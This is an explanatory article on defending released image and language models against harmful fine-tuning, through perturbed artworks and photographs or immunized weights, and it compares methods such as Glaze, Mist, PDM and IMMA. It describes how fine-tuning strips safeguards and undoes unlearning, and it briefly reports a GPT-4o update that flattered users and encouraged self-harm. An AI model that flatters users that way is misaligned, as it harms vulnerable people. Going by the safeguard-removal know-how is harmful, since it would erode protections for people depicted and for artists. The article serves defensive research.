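# Technical protections against harmful fine-tuning of released generative models: altering the weights versus altering the data

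## Released models, fine-tuning and the two places to protect

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or sound after training on a large collection of examples. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model often has billions of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them, as Stability AI did with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it.

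Anyone who can modify a model can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as training an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of cattle. But the same technique can teach a model to imitate a living painter or to put a real woman's face in pornography. From here on, "harmful fine-tuning" means further training a released model towards a use that its releaser, or the person or author affected, wants to prevent.

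Engineers have tried in two ways to make harmful fine-tuning fail, or at least require more resources. Weight-level protection changes the model before its release, while data-level protection changes an individual work, such as a painting or a portrait photograph, before its publication. Both interfere with the normal training process.

### How a model learns something new

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the output the trainer wants. Each step works out how a small change in every weight would alter the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is the same process, started from the released weights and run on a much smaller set of examples. For language models, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) writes the harmful case as a search for the weights

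$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta_t}(X),\,Y\big), \qquad t \le T$$

Here X is a prompt, Y the answer the fine-tuner wants, θ_t the weights after t steps, and T the number of steps the fine-tuner can run. Only the choice of data makes the formula specific to harmful fine-tuning. If customer-service transcripts replace the harmful set, the same formula describes an ordinary business project, which is why it is difficult to block harmful fine-tuning without also blocking ordinary fine-tuning.

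Text-to-image models mostly use a loss that looks odd at first, because it concerns noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses a training image x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z. The training program adds random noise ε to the latent, more or less of it according to a randomly drawn time step t, and the result is z_t. A network ε_θ then receives the noisy latent, the time step and a numerical version τ(y) of the caption y, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

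$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\ \right]$$

The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which mix text features with image features. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise a little at a time, and passes the cleaned latent through a decoder that turns it back into pixels. A model that has learned a painter's style has become good at predicting the noise added to that painter's pictures when the caption names the painter.

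Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, but methods that need less have made fine-tuning practical for hobbyists. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W₀, train only two thin matrices B and A, and add their product to the original, giving W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

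*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes an image model to draw one particular subject, such as a specific dog, using three to five photographs. It captions the photographs with a rare string of characters followed by the word "dog", and trains the model until it draws that dog when given the string. A second term in the loss trains the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated before fine-tuning, so that it does not start drawing every dog as this one. The run takes about five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

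Textual Inversion, introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), also needs only three to five images, but it changes none of the model's weights. Instead, it adds one new word and searches for the vector to represent it inside the text encoder that gives the lowest diffusion loss on those images. A weight-level protection therefore has to work both against DreamBooth, which can change the protected weights, and against Textual Inversion, which leaves them as released.

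### What people do with it

Sexual images of real people are the best documented misuse. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people. Many of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose. They report that a LoRA of this kind needs as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Models of specific people also make up most of the sexual fine-tunes in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan. The victims include children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the survivors again.

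Artists have a different complaint. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a "mimic" fine-tunes a model on as few as 20 pieces by one artist, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, and can then produce any subject in that artist's style. Independent illustrators rely largely on commissions, which they attract by posting samples online, and mimics now use those samples as training data. Imitations also push the originals down in search results, and some students have given up on the profession.

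Harmful fine-tuning of language models usually targets refusal. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, but a small amount of harmful data can quickly shift that behaviour, according to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

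A developer might go further and try to remove the dangerous ability from the model entirely. In image models this is called concept erasure. The developer fine-tunes the model so that the name of the unwanted concept produces something else, commonly whatever the model draws for an empty prompt. The equivalent for language models is unlearning, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous topic such as biological threats. Both methods work by adjusting the model's weights, which a later user can adjust again. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, found that LoRA restored erased artistic styles after a few passes through a small set of pictures. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning within dozens of steps. This kind of recovery is called relearning. A model's tamper resistance is the degree to which its safeguards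 survive changes to its weights or internal activations.

### Why licences and filters do not bind

Open-weight releases usually come with a licence that forbids harmful use, and often with a filter, a separate piece of software that checks the prompt or the output. Zheng and Yeh observe that users can disregard the licence and remove the filter. A licence may give its owner grounds for complaint afterwards, but it cannot stop someone from training the model on their own computer. A filter works on a company's server because users cannot reach its code, but they can delete it from their own machines.

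The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be built into the weights before release or applied to the data that fine-tuners will later want.

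### One artist, twenty pictures

Ida, an invented illustrator, draws in scratchy ink lines and has 20 pictures on her portfolio site. A company has published the weights of an image model. A stranger downloads the model and her pictures, captions each picture with her name, trains a LoRA on them for 15 minutes and generates a book cover in her style. The cover looks like her work, and a small publisher that might have hired her uses it.

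Before she posts a drawing, Ida can run it through software that computes a protective perturbation, a small change to the pixels that disrupts training on the picture. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and the perturbation budget caps how far any value may move, for example at 12 levels. In Shan and colleagues' design, the change pushes the picture's features towards another style. A visitor to the site still sees scratchy ink, but the encoder produces numbers closer to those of, perhaps, a thick oil painting. The stranger's LoRA then associates her name with the wrong style.

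Before releasing the model, the company can gather examples of Ida's style, simulate the stranger's fine-tuning on them, and adjust the weights until that training works poorly. This weight-level protection is called model immunization. It targets specific concepts or tasks and is meant to leave other fine-tuning possible. IMMA is an early version for image models. The method requires that the company already know of Ida or that she has asked to be included.

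In terms of the loss, Ida changes x and the company changes the stranger's starting value of θ. The stranger decides everything else. Neither defender can protect copies that are already released. The pictures Ida posted last year are still in circulation without a perturbation, and last year's model is still on people's hard drives without immunization.

### What each side controls

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the defender and the fine-tuner each control when the protection is in the weights. Until release, the defender has full access to the model and its original training data, picks a sample of the harmful material to practise on, and chooses which attacks to simulate. After release, the defender controls nothing. The fine-tuner uses other data and any training method, and may alter the weights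 before training begins. In Ida's case, the company's practice pictures and the stranger's 20 may have no images in common. Zheng and Yeh test relearning under this condition, using 20 images for immunization and 20 different ones for fine-tuning.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the fine-tuner's budget is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could afford to do that would not need the protected weights.

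For data-level protection, Shan and colleagues assume that the artist has a laptop and a publicly available feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns pictures into features. The mimic has the weights of a good model, copies of the art and considerable computing power. The researchers first assume that artist and mimic use the same extractor, which was reasonable when most mimics used Stable Diffusion, and later relax this assumption. In general, the defender has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which may differ from the one the attacker trains. The attacker can also find clean copies or try purification, which means processing the pictures so that the perturbation loses its effect. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), a data-level method for photographs of people, assumes that every image carries the perturbation. In its tests with four training images, the protection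 still worked when two were clean but weakened when more were. A person whose friends post photographs of her can't control how many clean images are available.

So the company has to protect its model against data it has not seen, and Ida has to protect her data against models she has not seen, some of which do not exist yet.

### What counts as success

Li and colleagues set three requirements for a protection. No feasible fine-tuning should yield a model that is good at the harmful task. The released model should still do its ordinary work as well as before. Honest users should still be able to fine-tune it for unrelated purposes, ideally with results as good as the original would give. The last two requirements rule out ruining the model to make harmful fine-tuning fail, which would protect Ida but leave the model useless.

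*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines the conditions more exactly. Let f be the harmfulness of the model's output and φ the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ however many steps the fine-tuner takes. Weak resistance means only that crossing φ takes more steps than the fine-tuner's budget allows. Weak resistance looks like the realistic aim, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Resistance should also generalise to harmful examples that the defender never used. Performance on harmless tasks should hold steady, and harmless fine-tuning should take about as many steps as before. The paper treats this last condition, trainability, as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But it warns that people with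 innocent purposes would then have a reason to break the protection, and would presumably share the method.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) offers a more precise criterion for a much simpler setting, in which the bad actor trains only a linear classifier on the model's features. The harmful task should be harder to learn from the immunized features than from the raw input, so that the bad actor would do better without the model.

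For experiments, Zheng and Yeh introduced the similarity gap ratio (SGR), the percentage by which protection lowers a fine-tuned model's score on the harmful task:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{protected}}}{U_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

U is the score after fine-tuning, for instance the similarity between the generated pictures and Ida's real ones. If the stranger scores 0.60 after fine-tuning the original model and 0.45 after fine-tuning the protected one, the SGR is 25. A negative value means protection made the harmful task easier to learn. Because the SGR is relative to the original model's score, a value of 25 doesn't show whether a publisher would still mistake the cover for Ida's work.

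Data-level protection has to disrupt training while keeping the image acceptable to the artist. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) notes that a stronger perturbation protects more but is easier to see. A protection score therefore means little without a visibility score. Shan and colleagues asked working artists to judge both protection and visibility, since whether a picture captures someone's style is subjective and artists have to accept the altered image.

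The perturbation must also disrupt training on models that its maker has not seen. *Location Matters* (2026) tests this with photographs of faces. It generates perturbations using one surrogate model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, then fine-tunes other versions of Stable Diffusion on the protected photographs, using both LoRA and Textual Inversion. None of these runs faithfully reproduced the person's face. However, ordinary JPEG compression, blurring and resizing removed part of the protective signal, and pictures on the internet are routinely compressed and resized even when no one means harm.

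## Developers' experiments with perturbing works before publication

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on a fixed set of images. Protective software such as Ida's uses the same calculation to adjust the pixels while keeping the weights fixed, and most designs do this to increase the loss. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still cause a model to make serious errors. Researchers had treated these for years as a weakness of image classifiers before some began using them for protection.

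### Computing a perturbation

The software first needs a surrogate model, because it can only work out how pixels affect a model whose weights it has. Stable Diffusion is the usual choice, being both public and popular with imitators. Ida then sets a budget, for instance 12 levels. A drawing of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and for every one of them the software computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower a chosen objective L. It moves each value one small step in the useful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and starts again from the changed picture. In the notation of *Anti-DreamBooth*, slightly simplified, the update is

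$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\eta}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

Here α is the size of a step, sgn keeps only the direction of each change, η is the budget, and Π_η pulls values back within that budget. With a budget of 12 levels, a value that starts at 120 and rises by two levels per step reaches 132 after six steps and can go no higher. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD. It commonly runs for 40 to a few hundred steps, because each step changes the picture and therefore the best direction for the next step.

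Most of the methods below share this loop and differ in L. *DCT-Shield* (2025) groups earlier methods by whether L concerns the encoded image, the predicted noise or both. Its own method perturbs an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Since L always depends on a surrogate model, the resulting perturbation may be useless against another model. *MIRAGE* (2026) states that perturbations against image editing do not transfer between diffusion models, though developers of protections against fine-tuning report some success across versions of Stable Diffusion.

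### Before the image generators

The oldest of these methods lowers the loss instead of raising it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, designed it to stop companies from training classifiers on people's photographs. A network learns from its errors, so if a faint pattern in every photograph is enough to predict the label, the error is close to zero and the network learns the pattern but little about the person. Later researchers have tried to certify the effect mathematically.

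The weakness of this approach is that its protection may not last. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that a trainer can often get around such patterns just by waiting for a newer model. A photograph published in 2021 keeps its original perturbation while models change, and that perturbation is as hard to update as the weights of a released model.

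Other early tools, such as Fawkes and LowKey, hid faces from recognition software by shifting their features far from those of the original photographs. Shan and colleagues found that both tools did poorly at protecting artists' work from image generators, even when the changes were highly visible. They explain that a face recogniser's features mostly encode identity, whereas a generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also encode objects, positions, colours and style. Shifting all of these by the same amount takes a much larger change to the pixels.

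### Shifting the encoded image

PhotoGuard, the tool that Salman and colleagues built, is meant to stop people from editing a photograph with an image model, for instance to place two men at a wedding they never attended. It does not address fine-tuning directly, but later methods borrowed its simplest objective:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

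E is the encoder, δ is the perturbation, and z_target might be the latent of a plain grey image. The photograph looks normal to a viewer, but the editing model receives something close to a grey rectangle. The model still follows the prompt, so it draws two men in wedding suits, but they are not the men in the photograph.

Salman and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, which runs the whole editing process and pushes its final output towards a grey image. This needed more memory than their 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they computed gradients through only a few of the denoising steps. Over 60 edits, they measured how much edits of protected photographs differed from edits of unprotected ones, using a standard statistic that is higher when the difference is larger. Random noise of the same strength scored 83, the encoder objective 131 and the full-process objective 168. The lower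 score for random noise shows that the effect comes from the direction of the pixel changes, not just from spoiling the photograph a little. They did not expect the protection to last by itself, so they proposed that companies train future models in a way that keeps today's perturbations working.

Glaze adapts the encoder objective to style. Shan and colleagues argue that a grey target wastes the budget, because it tries to erase the objects and the composition too, when only the style needs protecting. Nobody can write down which features make up a style, so Glaze avoids the question. It picks a target style that is reasonably far from the artist's own, has an image model repaint the artwork in that style, and uses the repainted version as the target:

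$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < p$$

Φ extracts the features, T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the picture x repainted in that style. If Ida draws a cat on a wall, the target is the same scene in thick oils. The two pictures differ mainly in style, so the optimisation concentrates its changes there. Glaze limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a cap on each pixel. Cloaking one picture took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

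Even a small shift in the features a generator learns can help protect an artist's work, because the generator's output is continuous and any shift shows up somewhere in the picture, often as an awkward blend of two styles. A face recogniser either identifies the right person or does not, and a small shift often leaves its answer unchanged. Shan and colleagues assume that imitators need good quality, which seems right for a book cover but less so for someone who only wants a rough likeness of the artist's work.

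### What artists thought of Glaze

Shan and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 people, nearly all of them artists, and showed them four real works by an artist beside four imitations. Respondents rated the protection on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two ratings as success. When the imitator had trained Stable Diffusion on cloaked art, 93.3% of ratings counted as success, compared with 4.6% for uncloaked art. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, the figure was 87.2%. Over 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures with the standard amount of change, and about a third would have posted versions with plainly visible distortion. Many already added watermarks or posted at low resolution.

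These are the best human judgements in the literature on perturbations, but raters could call the protection successful either because the imitation was in the wrong style or because it was a bad picture. When Shan and colleagues used a weaker image model, DALL·E-mega, respondents rated the protection as successful about 30% of the time even though nothing had been protected. With Stable Diffusion that baseline is under 5%, so the 93.3% is mostly due to Glaze. But the score does not separate imitators who got the wrong style from those who got a poor picture and might try again.

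Glaze came out as a free program in March 2023 and reached 740,000 downloads by June. Shan and colleagues told users that it was not a permanent solution. They also conceded that it does little for established artists, whose older works are already in other people's collections and whose styles have stopped changing.

### Nightshade

The same laboratory later built Nightshade, which is meant to damage models whose makers scrape pictures from the web without permission, whereas Glaze is meant to keep one artist's style from being learned. Nightshade's users perturb, for example, pictures of dogs so that a model extracts the features of cats, and leave the word "dog" in the caption. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL draws for a given word, and that the damage spreads to related words.

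Nightshade would do little to protect Ida from the stranger in the earlier example, who wants her style and does not care whether the model can draw a dog. It works as a deterrent because, if enough people use it, scraping becomes risky and licensed pictures become more attractive. Its tests do not address whether it protects any particular artist.

### Raising the denoising loss

A second family leaves the encoder's output alone and goes after the noise prediction. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced AdvDM, which looks for the perturbation that makes the picture as improbable as possible under the model. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so AdvDM raises the ordinary training loss:

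$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \rVert^2$$

where z_t is the noisy latent of the perturbed picture. At each step, the program draws a fresh time step and fresh noise, computes the gradient for that draw, and moves the pixels uphill. Individual draws are unreliable, but over many steps their errors average out.

The developers tested the perturbation mainly against Textual Inversion and measured precision, the share of generated pictures that an automatic test counts as resembling the training pictures. For photographs of aeroplanes, precision fell from 0.66 without protection to 0.30 with a budget of 2 levels, 0.09 with 4 and 0.04 with 8. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 also lowered precision, from 0.037 to 0.011, but raised the time per image from 6 seconds to 167.

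Textual Inversion is an easier test for AdvDM than DreamBooth because it never changes the network that AdvDM has attacked. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) compared the two objectives on paintings by Van Gogh, with a perturbation budget of 17 levels. DreamBooth reached a precision of 0.88 on clean paintings. Raising the denoising loss reduced this to 0.38, shifting the encoded image reduced it to 0.26, and a weighted sum of the two objectives reduced it to 0.04. Shifting the encoded image probably worked better than raising the loss because DreamBooth retrains the denoising network but usually leaves the encoder frozen, so errors in the encoded image survive.

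Liang and Wu prefer the denoising objective against Textual Inversion, but the evidence for it is weak. Precision was 0.02 with that objective and 0.04 with the encoder objective, a difference of one picture out of the 50 generated. The choice of target had a clearer effect. Under DreamBooth, steering the encoded paintings towards a black image left precision at 0.28, while steering them towards a photograph of a building brought it to zero. A target with strong contrast apparently gives the fine-tuned model something definite to learn in place of Van Gogh's style. Mist became a common baseline, and Zheng and Yeh later compared IMMA with it.

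### Perturbing against a model that will change

The general difficulty is that the stranger's final model depends on the perturbed pictures themselves. *Anti-DreamBooth* states this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\delta}\ A(\theta^{*}, X) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i), \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \eta$$

The quantity A measures how well the fine-tuned model draws the person shown in the clean photographs X. Evaluating a single candidate perturbation exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run. A company that immunizes a model has the same nested problem, except that it changes the weights instead of the pixels.

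Existing methods solve this optimization problem only approximately. The simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth fine-tunes a surrogate model on clean photographs, freezes it, and then perturbs the photographs to raise the surrogate's denoising loss. The stronger version briefly trains a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses the copy to improve the perturbation, and trains the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs. It repeats these steps so that later rounds optimize the perturbation against a model that has started to adapt to it.

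Anti-DreamBooth's developers count a defence as successful if the generated pictures are badly distorted, contain no recognisable person or show somebody else. They call a test "convenient" when the defender knows the attacker's base model, caption and rare string in advance, and they report that the defence succeeded in every such test. This assumption is generous, but their justification for it was reasonable in early 2023, when Stable Diffusion was the only strong public model and most people left the default caption in place.

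MetaCloak (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the defender knows the model. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) describes it as optimising each perturbation against a pool of surrogate models and under random transformations of the picture, so that the perturbation does not fit a single model or file too closely. This makes the method slower, because every surrogate has to be trained and queried.

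### Pushing every error the same way

Zheng, Liang and Wu (2025), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, argued for making the prediction error consistent rather than as large as possible, which was the obvious strategy by then. Their method, ACE, steers the model's noise prediction for every protected picture towards one fixed pattern, the latent of a chosen target image.

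A simplified example, in which an error is just two numbers, shows why consistency could help. If an untargeted perturbation gives one of Ida's drawings the error (0, 5) and another the error (0, −5), both errors are large, but they cancel, so a model trained on the pair has no common mistake to correct. If both drawings have the error (4, 0), fine-tuning teaches the model to compensate for it. The model then keeps compensating when it draws something new, such as the book cover, and adds a distortion that none of the drawings contained.

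The current example of this approach is the protective diffusion model (PDM), from *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Its developers start from the gradient that the stranger's training follows. Write the network's noise prediction as ε̂ and the actual noise as ε. The loss is the squared length of the residual r = ε̂ − ε, and by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\,J_\theta^{\top}\, r$$

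The Jacobian J is a table of how much each part of the prediction changes when each trainable number changes. It depends on what the stranger chooses to train, such as a LoRA or the whole network. But for a given picture, caption and draw of noise, the residual r is the same for every method when training begins. Ida cannot know the stranger's J, so her software should work on r. This is an approximation, since r changes as soon as the weights do.

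The developers then choose a target image and record the surrogate's average residual on it, r_t. Their target residual projection (TRP) loss is

$$L_{\text{TRP}} = -\frac{\langle r_p,\, r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

where r_p is the residual of the protected picture. Lowering this loss makes r_p longer in the direction of r_t and ignores every other direction. A more natural choice might be to bring r_p as close as possible to r_t, but the squared distance contains a trap:

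$$\lVert r_p - r_t\rVert^2 = \lVert r_p\rVert^2 - 2\langle r_p, r_t\rangle + \lVert r_t\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the stranger's own training loss. Software that minimises the distance is partly doing the stranger's work.

A test on ten people supports this. The score multiplies the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds a face by the similarity of those faces to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. Without protection, the score was 0.406. Only enlarging the residual, as AdvDM does, gave 0.346, and ACE gave 0.255. Bringing r_p close to r_t gave 0.360, while the TRP loss gave 0.069. The residuals were longest under the AdvDM objective, at 57, compared with 52 for TRP and 41 for clean photographs. The length of the residual is therefore a poor guide to protection, which undercuts the original reasoning behind the denoising family. Its direction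 also matters, since a projection onto ACE's target did no better than 0.247.

In the same comparison, TRP's protection depended heavily on how large a perturbation was allowed. With a cap of 2 levels, TRP left the score at 0.405, which is practically no protection. The score fell to 0.338 at 4 levels, 0.134 at 8 and 0.069 at 12.

### Training a model to make the perturbations

Searching for a perturbation using PGD with the TRP loss takes about ten seconds per picture, which is acceptable for one portrait but tedious for an album. PDM replaces this search with a small diffusion model of 36 million parameters that generates perturbations. Its developers train the model in stages.

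The developers first run PGD on 10,000 images, half faces and half artworks, and save the perturbations. They vary the number and size of the steps from image to image to give the generator a range of solutions to learn from. The generator then learns to turn random noise into a perturbation like the saved ones, given the clean picture and the target residual. With imitation alone, its results are well short of PGD's, so the developers add a final stage. They apply the generator's own perturbations to pictures, pass the protected pictures through Stable Diffusion, and adjust the generator to lower the TRP loss directly. During this stage, they also randomly compress, resize or add noise to some of the pictures to prepare for purification. Training is done once and takes about 34 hours of graphics-card time. After that, the generator protects a new picture in 50 denoising steps, without using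 Stable Diffusion.

The developers compared their method with earlier ones by giving each a perturbation budget of 12 levels, protecting four pictures for each of 20 people and 20 artists, and training a LoRA on every set. The table shows the results for pictures left unprocessed between protection and training, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as both surrogate and target. The style score measures similarity to the artist's real work, so lower is again better for the artist.

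| Protection | What it changes | Face score | Style score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.443 | 0.379 | – |
| PhotoGuard | encoded image | 0.151 | 0.254 | 4.3 |
| Mist | encoded image and denoising loss | 0.152 | 0.263 | 11 |
| AdvDM | denoising loss | 0.345 | 0.359 | 11 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | denoising loss, changing surrogate | 0.311 | 0.324 | 92 |
| MetaCloak | denoising loss, pool of surrogates | 0.331 | 0.330 | 1,667 |
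| ACE | direction of the prediction | 0.185 | 0.329 | 34 |
| PDM | direction of the residual | 0.061 | 0.156 | 1.04 |

The face score of 0.061 reflects two effects, either of which would satisfy someone worried about fake pornography. The detector found no face in 39% of the generated pictures, compared with 2.5% when the photographs were unprotected. Where it did find a face, the similarity to the person fell from 0.454 to 0.106.

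MetaCloak's 1,667 seconds include about 1,082 spent preparing surrogates, which the software does only once per person. Each further photograph of that person takes roughly 585 seconds, which narrows the gap somewhat, but PDM is still several hundred times faster. The RID network is also quick, taking a quarter of a second, though its face score was a weak 0.362. Devulapally and colleagues report under 0.2 seconds for a network that perturbs the latent instead of the pixels, but their protection scores all come from purified images, so they can't be compared with the scores above.

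On faces, PDM's full-strength perturbation was also the most visible in the comparison by LPIPS, at 0.244. Anticipating the objection that PDM wins simply by adding more noise, the developers scaled the perturbation down to 0.191, making it less visible than most of its rivals. The face score rose only to 0.084, still far better than the rest, so more noise alone does not explain PDM's lead.

### Voice and music

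Sound can be protected in much the same way, except that the perturbation budget has to be based on human hearing. A loud note hides a faint one close to it in pitch, so changes can be placed where the recording will mask them. AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) perturbs a speech recording so that voice-cloning software extracts the characteristics of a different speaker. Its developers report success rates above 95% against five speech synthesisers. Many of these tools copy a voice from one short sample with no fine-tuning, so the problem is closer to PhotoGuard's than to Glaze's. For instrumental music, HarmonyCloak (Meerza, Sun and Liu, 2025) uses the idea behind unlearnable examples, adding faint sound that drives the training loss towards zero so that a music generator learns little from the piece. As with images, the musician or speaker has to choose the perturbation without knowing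 which model will be used.

### When the ranking depends on the test

A developer's experiment can establish cause and effect because the protected and unprotected runs use the same photographs, training recipe and random seeds. If one model draws the person and the other draws smears, the perturbation caused the difference. Nearly all the results above establish causation in this way.

The ranking of the methods is less certain, because comparisons disagree. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested several of the same methods on the same face collection, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. Their own method, which perturbs photographs by way of the middle layers of the denoising network, came first. Surprisingly, photographs protected with AdvDM led to *better* likenesses than unprotected ones, with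 an identity similarity of 0.763 against 0.690. CAAT, which concentrates on the cross-attention layers, protected better than ACE (0.555 against 0.608). In the PDM comparison, however, ACE protected much better than CAAT (0.214 against 0.358), and AdvDM gave slight protection.

Xu and colleagues allowed a third of the other study's budget and had 20 photographs of each person instead of four, and their attacker produced much closer likenesses to begin with. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Neither study isolates the cause, which a person choosing a tool would need to know.

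The "PhotoGuard" in the table also differs from the original. It steers photographs towards a patterned target image, whereas Salman and colleagues suggested a grey one, so its good result is partly due to Mist's finding about targets. The result does not refute Shan and colleagues, who judged the original unsuitable for preventing style mimicry. The comparison ran Anti-DreamBooth with a different surrogate from the one in its official scripts, and it scored RID on paintings as well as faces, although RID had been trained only on faces. The comparison omits Glaze, the one tool that hundreds of thousands of artists have downloaded.

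The larger limitation is that the developers also design the attack. They decide which model the stranger starts from, how long the training runs and whether anyone cleans the pictures first, and they tune the perturbation with those choices in mind. But the stranger in Ida's case can keep trying different methods on the same 20 drawings.

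## Developers' experiments with altered image-model weights

The company in Ida's example can instead immunize its model before release. IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh introduced in 2023, started this line of work for text-to-image models, partly so that artists wouldn't have to perturb every picture. It simulates the stranger's fine-tuning and uses the result to look for weights from which training on the chosen concept works poorly.

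### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

Write θ for the model's weights, φ for the numbers the fine-tuner trains (such as a LoRA's small matrices), c for the concept, and L_A for the loss of a fine-tuning method A. IMMA solves the same kind of nested problem as Anti-DreamBooth, with the weights in place of the pixels:

$$\max_{\theta \in S}\ L_A(x_I,\, c;\ \theta,\, \phi^{*}) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ L_A(x_A,\, c;\ \theta,\, \phi)$$

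The right-hand part is the stranger's problem of finding the φ that best fits some training images, x_A. The left-hand part is the company's problem of changing θ so that the loss on other images of the same concept, x_I, stays high even with that φ.

IMMA makes about a thousand small changes to the model's weights, θ. Running a full fine-tuning after each change would take too long, so the simulated attacker takes only one gradient step per round. One step from scratch would simulate only a weak attack, so the attacker starts from the previous round's fine-tuned parameters, φ, which still fit reasonably well because θ has hardly changed. If the fine-tuning method trains the model's own weights, as DreamBooth does, IMMA copies the attacker's new values into the model before making the developer's next change. When Zheng and Yeh left out either of these details, DreamBooth still learned the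 concept.

Zheng and Yeh limited S, the set of weights the company may change, to the cross-attention layers, where the model takes in the caption. Immunizing a model with a concept erased against LoRA fine-tuning took six minutes on one data-centre graphics card, about as long as the fine-tuning that immunization simulates.

Zheng and Yeh also tried a simpler method, which skipped the rehearsal and only raised the model's loss on the concept, in this case a particular wooden pot. This ruined the model. When they used DreamBooth to teach it an unrelated purse, the pictures came out badly. The loss has no upper limit, and training can raise it by damaging layers that every other subject depends on.

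A high starting loss is not much of an obstacle to fine-tuning. If a model had a single weight w and its loss on Ida's style were (w − 3)², pushing w from 2 to −7 would raise the loss from 1 to 100 but also make the slope steeper. A fine-tuner who changed w by a tenth of the slope at each step would move it 2 units in the first step and 1.6 in the second, and after ten steps the loss would be back to about 1.2. The rehearsal is meant to find weights where the loss stays high after training has begun.

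### Bringing back erased objects

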